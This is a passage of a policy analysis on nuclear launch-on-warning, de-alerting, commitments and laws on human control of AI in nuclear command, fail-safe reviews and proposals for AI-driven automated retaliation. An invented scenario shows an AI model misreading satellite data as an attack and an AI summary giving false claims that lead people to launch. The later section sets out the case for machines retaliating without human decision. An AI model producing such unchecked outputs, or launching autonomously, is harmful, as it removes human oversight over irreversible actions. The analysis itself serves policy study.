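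The more important dispute is about how much the option influences the president. Blair argued that war plans required destroying more targets than the military could after absorbing an attack, which created strong pressure to launch early whatever the official policy was. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina similarly believe that current policy could push a president into launching. No American false alarm is known to have reached the stage at which a president had to choose, so although officials can reply that no president has ever given in to that pressure, this is weak evidence of what one would do.

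### The case against waiting

It is unclear how many silo missiles a president would lose by waiting. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of these missiles survived a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before, partly because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos. These findings depend on assumptions about how accurate and reliable Russian missiles are. Submarines are a stronger reason to wait, since they carry most deployed American warheads and are very hard to find at sea.

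Weaver argues that the silo missiles matter most in a surprise attack, when the bombers are not on alert and fewer submarines are at sea. In a crisis, the United States could put more bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, so it would lose less by waiting. Knight-Boyle warns that these preparations could alarm an adversary. But if Weaver is right, a delay does the least harm in a crisis after the forces have dispersed, when leaders are also most likely to believe a false alarm.

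The command system is harder to protect than the submarines. Blair, who favoured de-alerting, argued that surviving weapons would be of limited use if an attack destroyed the communications needed to direct them. The United States has airborne command posts so that it can still direct its weapons after such an attack. One E-4B aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes, and the E-6B can send launch orders to submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Nobody can test whether this system would work after a large nuclear attack.

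Ford would therefore keep the missiles on alert but strengthen the command system and missile defences, so that presidents had less reason to launch early. The political scientist Peter Feaver also hopes that missile defence could give presidents more time. Knight-Boyle replies that Russia and China have cited American defences as a reason for developing new weapons, and that they could build enough missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. Strengthening communications has no comparable drawback.

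Opponents of delay also fear that it would weaken deterrence. STRATCOM has argued that the ability to respond rapidly makes it harder for an enemy to plan a first strike, because the enemy cannot count on hitting missiles in their silos. Perry and Collina answer that retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an attack. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that threatening to launch on warning would deter anyone, since an enemy might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war over a possible mistake.

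The most difficult objection is that de-alerting could cause a race to restore alert in a crisis, with each country rushing to prepare its missiles for fear that the other would finish first. Whichever country finished first would be tempted to strike while the other's missiles were still unready. Critics compare this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on attacking before Russia could finish mobilising its army. The US decided in its 2010 review to keep missiles on alert, partly for this reason.

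Inspections might not solve the problem. Ford points out that if each country could see the other preparing its missiles, the race would start sooner. If neither could see the other's preparations, each might secretly keep some missiles ready.

Cartwright and Dvorkin believe that surviving forces would deter an attack without the need to launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists concludes that countries would then have no reason to restore alert, and so would not race to do so. This is convincing if each country's submarines or mobile missiles are secure and its leaders trust them, because a country that won the race could destroy some silos but would still face retaliation. The argument is weaker for a country that depends on its silos, and frightened leaders might restore alert even when they did not need to. Making silo missiles slower to launch while leaving submarines on patrol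 is therefore safer than making all missiles slower to launch.

### When preventing accidents makes deliberate war more likely

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) uses a model to compare the danger of launching by accident with the danger of being unable to respond to a real attack. It considers four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning.

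The model takes as inputs the reliability of the satellites, radars, communication links and computers that produce a warning. It also includes the locks and codes that control a launch, and what Paté-Cornell and Neu call a "very crude" analysis of how many weapons would survive an attack. For each policy, the model calculates the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a malfunction or the attack would prevent a response. They then examined how both probabilities changed when a country moved from launch on impact to a faster policy.

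They concluded that the method was simple but powerful enough to clarify the trade-offs. The abstract contains no policy recommendation. Even good estimates of both probabilities would not be enough to choose a policy, because a country also has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, and the policy may change how likely an attack is.

Ford's main argument is that measures against accidental war can make deliberate war more likely if they tempt an enemy to strike first or start a race to put forces back on alert. Measures against deliberate war can also make accidental war more likely. Keeping missiles ready to launch may discourage a deliberate attack, but it leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Sending submarines close to an enemy's coast may strengthen the threat of retaliation, but it shortens the enemy's warning time.

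The two-sensor example used earlier assumed one real attack in a thousand years and a shared fault that led the two sensors to confirm a false alarm about once every 36 years. If leaders launched in response to one in three of these confirmed false alarms, there would be a mistaken launch about once every 110 years. A delay that prevented all of these launches would do more harm than good only if it made deliberate attacks more than about ten times as frequent, counting both kinds of war as equally bad.

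If the sensors were fully independent, they would confirm a false alarm only once in 400 years, and a mistaken launch would occur about once in 1,200 years. A delay would then do more harm than good if it made deliberate attacks more than about 1.8 times as frequent. A better warning system reduces the benefit of a delay. Nobody knows how much a delay would change the rate of attack, so people who agree about the danger of false alarms can still disagree about whether to require a delay.

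Some measures avoid most of this trade-off. A command system that can survive an attack makes waiting safer and a first strike less attractive. Barrett suggests that the United States could also reduce Russia's fear of a first strike, for example by using less accurate submarine warheads, although this would conflict with its policy of being able to attack Russian nuclear forces. The Pentagon's current review may weaken part of that policy. Its leader, Elbridge Colby, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", or attacking an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do, according to the Arms Control Association.

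### Who would get the minutes that AI saves

Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts expect AI to improve warning data and give leaders more time to decide. The history of warning satellites gives some reason to doubt this. Ford notes that in the 1970s the satellites added about 15 minutes to the expected American warning of a Soviet ICBM attack. Officers gained time to compare sensors, but the extra warning also made it practical to launch before impact, and the United States adopted launch under attack by the end of the decade. Fear that the silos would not survive an attack also influenced that decision.

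Commanders might use up the time saved by faster software in the same way, by shortening the time allowed for assessment or by offering more options. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that the command had worked for decades to reduce the time it needs to write new strike plans in a crisis. If AI could write them in minutes, a president might have more plans to compare in the same seven minutes.

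A short mandatory delay could reserve some of the time for checking. In a land-based attack, the radars should report by minute 15, and the deadline for saving every silo missile is minute 17. On Blair's timetable, a rule against launching before the radars have had time to report would therefore still allow every silo missile to be saved, but it would leave only two minutes to consider the result. Under such a rule, the president could use the three minutes that AI might save to ask questions while waiting for the radars.

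In the submarine example, the briefing would still end two minutes after the deadline for saving every silo missile, even with the same amount of time gained. The president would have to accept the possible loss of some missiles or decide before hearing all the evidence.

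## Laws and commitments on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly promised or endorsed human control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes their statements. These statements mainly address the risk of a machine launching weapons on its own, and most do little about the risk of a person launching them because of a machine's false report.

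Several governments use the phrase "human in the loop". Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if a person must select specific targets and authorise an attack on them before a weapon can attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act without approval but a person can stop it. The definition gives little guidance on what a human in the loop of a warning system would have to do, because such a system doesn't attack anything. Forwarding a report might be enough, or the person might have to check it against the sensor data first.

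### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This commitment is political and has no legal force.

The word "informing" makes the promise broader than most because it covers attack warnings, which inform a decision to retaliate. But the three governments did not explain which actions are critical or how much a person must do to count as involved. They set no test for the software that produces a warning, no threshold for confirming one and no delay before a launch.

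The Biden administration repeated the promise in its nuclear review that October, pledging to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions that inform a president's decision or carry it out. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026 in slightly different words. It promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions", but did not mention all critical actions. On a narrow reading, one person somewhere in the process of informing the president would be enough. However, the drafters may not have intended a change, and "in all cases" could make the promise stronger.

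In a narrower joint statement in November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. It sets no test, threshold or delay and has no means of enforcement, and Biden has since left office. Its main value is that China and the United States agreed on any wording at all. In a white paper a year later, China wrote that relevant weapons should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose does not cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm, since such a launch is authorised.

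Other governments have mostly promised human control over the final decision. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any AI in its strategic systems, which implies that those systems might contain AI. Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the United States, Britain and France, it has also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the wording about informing and executing decisions.

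Russia calls human control an important constraint on military AI, but it opposes including terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection to vague terms is reasonable, but an inspector would want to measure the reliability and traceability of a warning system.

Before the 2026 NPT review conference, governments restated these positions in their national reports. The American report contained the reworded promise, and France referred to the 2022 commitment. Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, with strict oversight by its top leaders. None of the three statements adds a rule for checking a warning. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that there were still no agreed definitions or limits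 for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce human control.

### American law and Pentagon rules

Congress put a version of the principle into section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. Under the section, it is US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" a president's decisions on nuclear use. As a statement of policy, this has less force than a ban. Because the requirement concerns "execution", the human action comes after the president has decided, and a crew that authenticates an order and fires its missiles meets it, whatever led the president to give the order.

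In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode welcomed the law, describing it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while leaving the final authorisation to people.

The Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and makes officials review certain autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it. It covers weapon systems, so it would not normally apply to software that only reports or assesses an attack.

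In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would turn the directive's review process into law and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023.

The more natural reading of the ban is that AI may not make the launch decision itself, though asking a model whether an attack is real might also count as using AI *for* that decision. The committee's other choices support the narrower reading. It left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

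Other parts of the draft could do more to prevent false alarms than the ban itself:

- Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to intervene, shut a system down or take manual control.
- The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

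The record would fill a gap like the one that Hart and Goldwater found at NORAD in 1980. The testing might not be thorough, because the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The draft presents these requirements as rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, and it is unclear how far they would apply to nuclear warning. Nothing in the Arms Control Association's account suggests that the draft would require a second source to confirm an attack or make a president wait.

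The committee's draft was not law, and the text prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December 2026.

### The United Nations resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

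The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers more of the warning process than any of the national commitments. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including the systems that carry warnings. In the preamble, it expresses concern that AI could distort the information available to decision-makers, shorten the time to respond and produce "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs".

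The operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's requests, urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. They also call for common understandings and put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session. They do not turn the concerns above into technical requirements, such as an accuracy test, a confirmation threshold or a minimum delay.

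Despite the verb "demands", the resolution is not legally binding. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, values it mainly as a starting point for negotiations and notes that states still have to work out what control and oversight mean in practice. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also calls it a cautious step, limited by rivalry between states and uneven commitments.

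Some supporters wanted the text to go further. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made it much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which still refused to support it. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically requires.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it covers | Test, confirmation threshold or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
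| US, British and French commitment, 2022 | Three governments, politically | The launch order and critical actions that inform it | None |
| Biden and Xi statement, 2024 | Two governments, politically | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638, 2025 defence act | The US government, as a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decision | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The Pentagon | Autonomous weapons | Reviews of weapons, but no rule for attack warnings |
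| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Nobody unless it becomes law | The launch decision, plus wider rules for military AI | Testing criteria, but no known threshold or delay |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody legally | All nuclear command, control and communications | None |

### How a mistaken launch could follow the rules

These texts require little of a warning, as an invented example shows. Suppose sunlight on high clouds produces a cluster of bright spots in the satellite data, as it probably did in 1983. An AI model classifies them as 40 missiles, with a confidence score of 97 per cent. An officer can see the model's conclusion but not the readings behind it, and four minutes after the first detection reports high confidence in an attack. Another officer reads out an AI-written intelligence summary, which wrongly states that the enemy has been dispersing its forces.

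The STRATCOM commander briefs the president, who orders retaliation before the ground radars could have detected any missiles. Crews authenticate the order and launch, so people have acted at every stage of the response to an attack that never happened.

The launch satisfies the Biden and Xi statement because a human made the decision, and section 1638 because human crews carried it out. On its natural reading, the Senate committee's ban would not apply, since no AI decided to launch. Directive 3000.09 would add no requirements for the warning software.

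The 2022 commitment and the UN resolution are harder to judge because both cover more than the launch order. Officers were involved in informing the president and had the authority to reject the model's report, so a government could argue that it had kept its promise. A critic could reply that the first officer had no real control, because the officer could not check what the model had done. Neither text has a definition that would settle the argument.

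The example would clearly violate a more specific rule, such as one that required officers to see each sensor's result separately or forbade them to report high confidence until a different kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. Military procedures may already contain such rules. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction is much more detailed than any of these public promises, and its most sensitive parts are secret. A country may therefore have safeguards that its public texts do not mention, but other countries cannot tell from those texts whether it does.

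The promises still have some use because they rule out letting a machine decide by itself to launch, and their wording is simple enough that rivals have been able to agree on that much. A confirmation threshold would be much harder to negotiate because it would reveal how each country's warning system works and perhaps how an enemy could defeat it.

### Why nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution

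In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three countries, the United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They did not object to human control, and they repeated their 2022 commitment to it. Their complaint has some support, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as checking that countries are keeping to agreements, but not that AI might reduce false alarms. Still, the omission is a weak reason to reject a demand that the three governments say they already meet.

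American opposition to international regulation may also have played a part. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" for AI, but the delegation was explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general. France and Britain did not vote against that resolution, so their objection seems to have been specific to the nuclear one.

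Russia objected to the forum and the timing. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argues that nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from wider questions of strategic stability and that the countries with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion. Russia also considered the resolution premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own promise that human judgment plays a decisive role.

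India abstained, although it repeated that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate considered the subject too complex and the concepts too unsettled. India also believed AI might improve nuclear command systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

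RSIS reports that China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how countries manage those systems and what they disclose about them. Israel and North Korea spoke before the vote, but about other resolutions.

RSIS infers that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behavior, though none of the governments gave this reason. Such a motive would explain why countries voted against a principle they had already accepted. A government can interpret its own promise as it likes, but the resolution gives other countries a basis for asking how it is keeping that promise.

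### Fail-safe reviews

A country can also look for weaknesses in its own systems without waiting for an agreement. In a fail-safe review, a government commissions an independent examination of its nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways they could contribute to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

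In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organisation, thinks promises of human control are important but insufficient. AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, so it can influence how leaders interpret a warning even if it has no access to the launch system. Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI.

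She also argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Few people have the knowledge to question all three, because most developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need experts in both fields.

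For attack warning, a review of this kind might proceed as follows:

1. The reviewers list every AI system that could influence a warning, including intelligence tools outside the nuclear command.
2. They trace where each system's output goes and whether the recipients can tell that AI produced it.
3. On separate test equipment, they insert false reports and record who notices, how long it takes and what evidence exposes the error.
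4. They look for common causes of failure, such as one model that processes data from two supposedly independent sensors.
5. They repeat the tests after important changes to the software.

These steps are an illustration based on known failures, not the Nuclear Threat Initiative's own procedure. They would have a good chance of exposing the problem in the invented launch, because reviewers would find an officer reporting high confidence without access to the sensor readings. A similar exercise in the Chinese ship case might have shown that readers could not tell an AI-written report from an analyst's.

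Independent review matters because the people who run a system have reasons to play down its faults. Odom made this point in 1980 when he asked for an outside commission on the NORAD alarms. But the government decides how much access an independent team gets to secret systems, whether to publish its findings and whether to act on them. Other countries might hear only that a review had taken place. Reviewers can also miss failures nobody has imagined, and a review every few years could soon be out of date if developers keep updating the models.

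Even so, fail-safe reviews avoid several of the objections to the UN resolution. A government can conduct one without revealing its procedures to rivals or agreeing with them on a definition of AI. It also has a selfish reason to do so, since a false alarm could draw it into a nuclear war. Countries that want to build trust could share the questions they asked without disclosing the weaknesses they found.

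### The case for automated retaliation

Some strategists think that keeping a human in control could weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to kill the leaders before they could order retaliation, or expect them to hesitate. If a machine were certain to retaliate, the enemy would have less reason to attack.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions the president had made before the crisis. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave an American president too little time to respond.

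Automation could also make a threat more believable in a crisis that has not yet become nuclear. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy the leader's own country. Handing the decision to a machine makes it harder for the leader to back down, which strategists call tying one's hands.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. The researchers varied Russia's nuclear threat to compare threats involving an automated launch system with vaguer threats and with explicit threats that left the launch to humans.

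The results supported the theory, as automated threats could make participants more likely to believe Russia and more willing to back down. Including politicians makes the results more informative than a survey of the public alone, but they were answering questions about an imaginary crisis. Leaders in a real crisis would have intelligence about whether the system existed, advice from allies and time to look for other responses. They might also try to disable the system before it could act.

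The experiments are weaker evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal because it is meant to deter a nuclear attack, whereas Russia used the threat in the scenario to protect an invasion. If automation strengthens threats in general, it helps aggressors as well as defenders. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. They warn that reducing human control is extremely dangerous and increases the risk of nuclear war, and that governments might adopt automated systems for aggression because the threats work.

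Promises of human control may be more useful against automated threats than against false warnings. An automated threat can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that used one would have to break its promise openly and could not avoid the embarrassment by keeping the system secret.

The earlier two-sensor example gives a rough idea of how dangerous automating launch decisions could be. With a shared fault, both sensors confirmed a false alarm about once every 36 years. If human leaders launched after one in three of these alarms, a machine that always launched would cause an extra mistaken war about every 54 years. The example assumed one real attack in a thousand years, so automation would start far more wars than it could prevent, even if it deterred every attack.

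With fully independent sensors, automation would cause about one extra mistaken war every 600 years. It could then prevent more wars than it caused, but only if attacks would otherwise happen more often than that and the machine deterred nearly all of them. These figures depend on invented error rates and assume that human leaders would often act on a confirmed false alarm. If leaders are more cautious, automation looks worse.

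The calculation applies to a machine that acts on sensor warnings. The strongest case for automation is for a system that retaliates only after nuclear explosions on its country's territory. Such a system would make far fewer mistakes, and it might reduce the pressure to launch on warning by reassuring leaders that they could safely wait. However, a government could get much of the same benefit and keep human control by leaving the launch order to an officer, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimeter.
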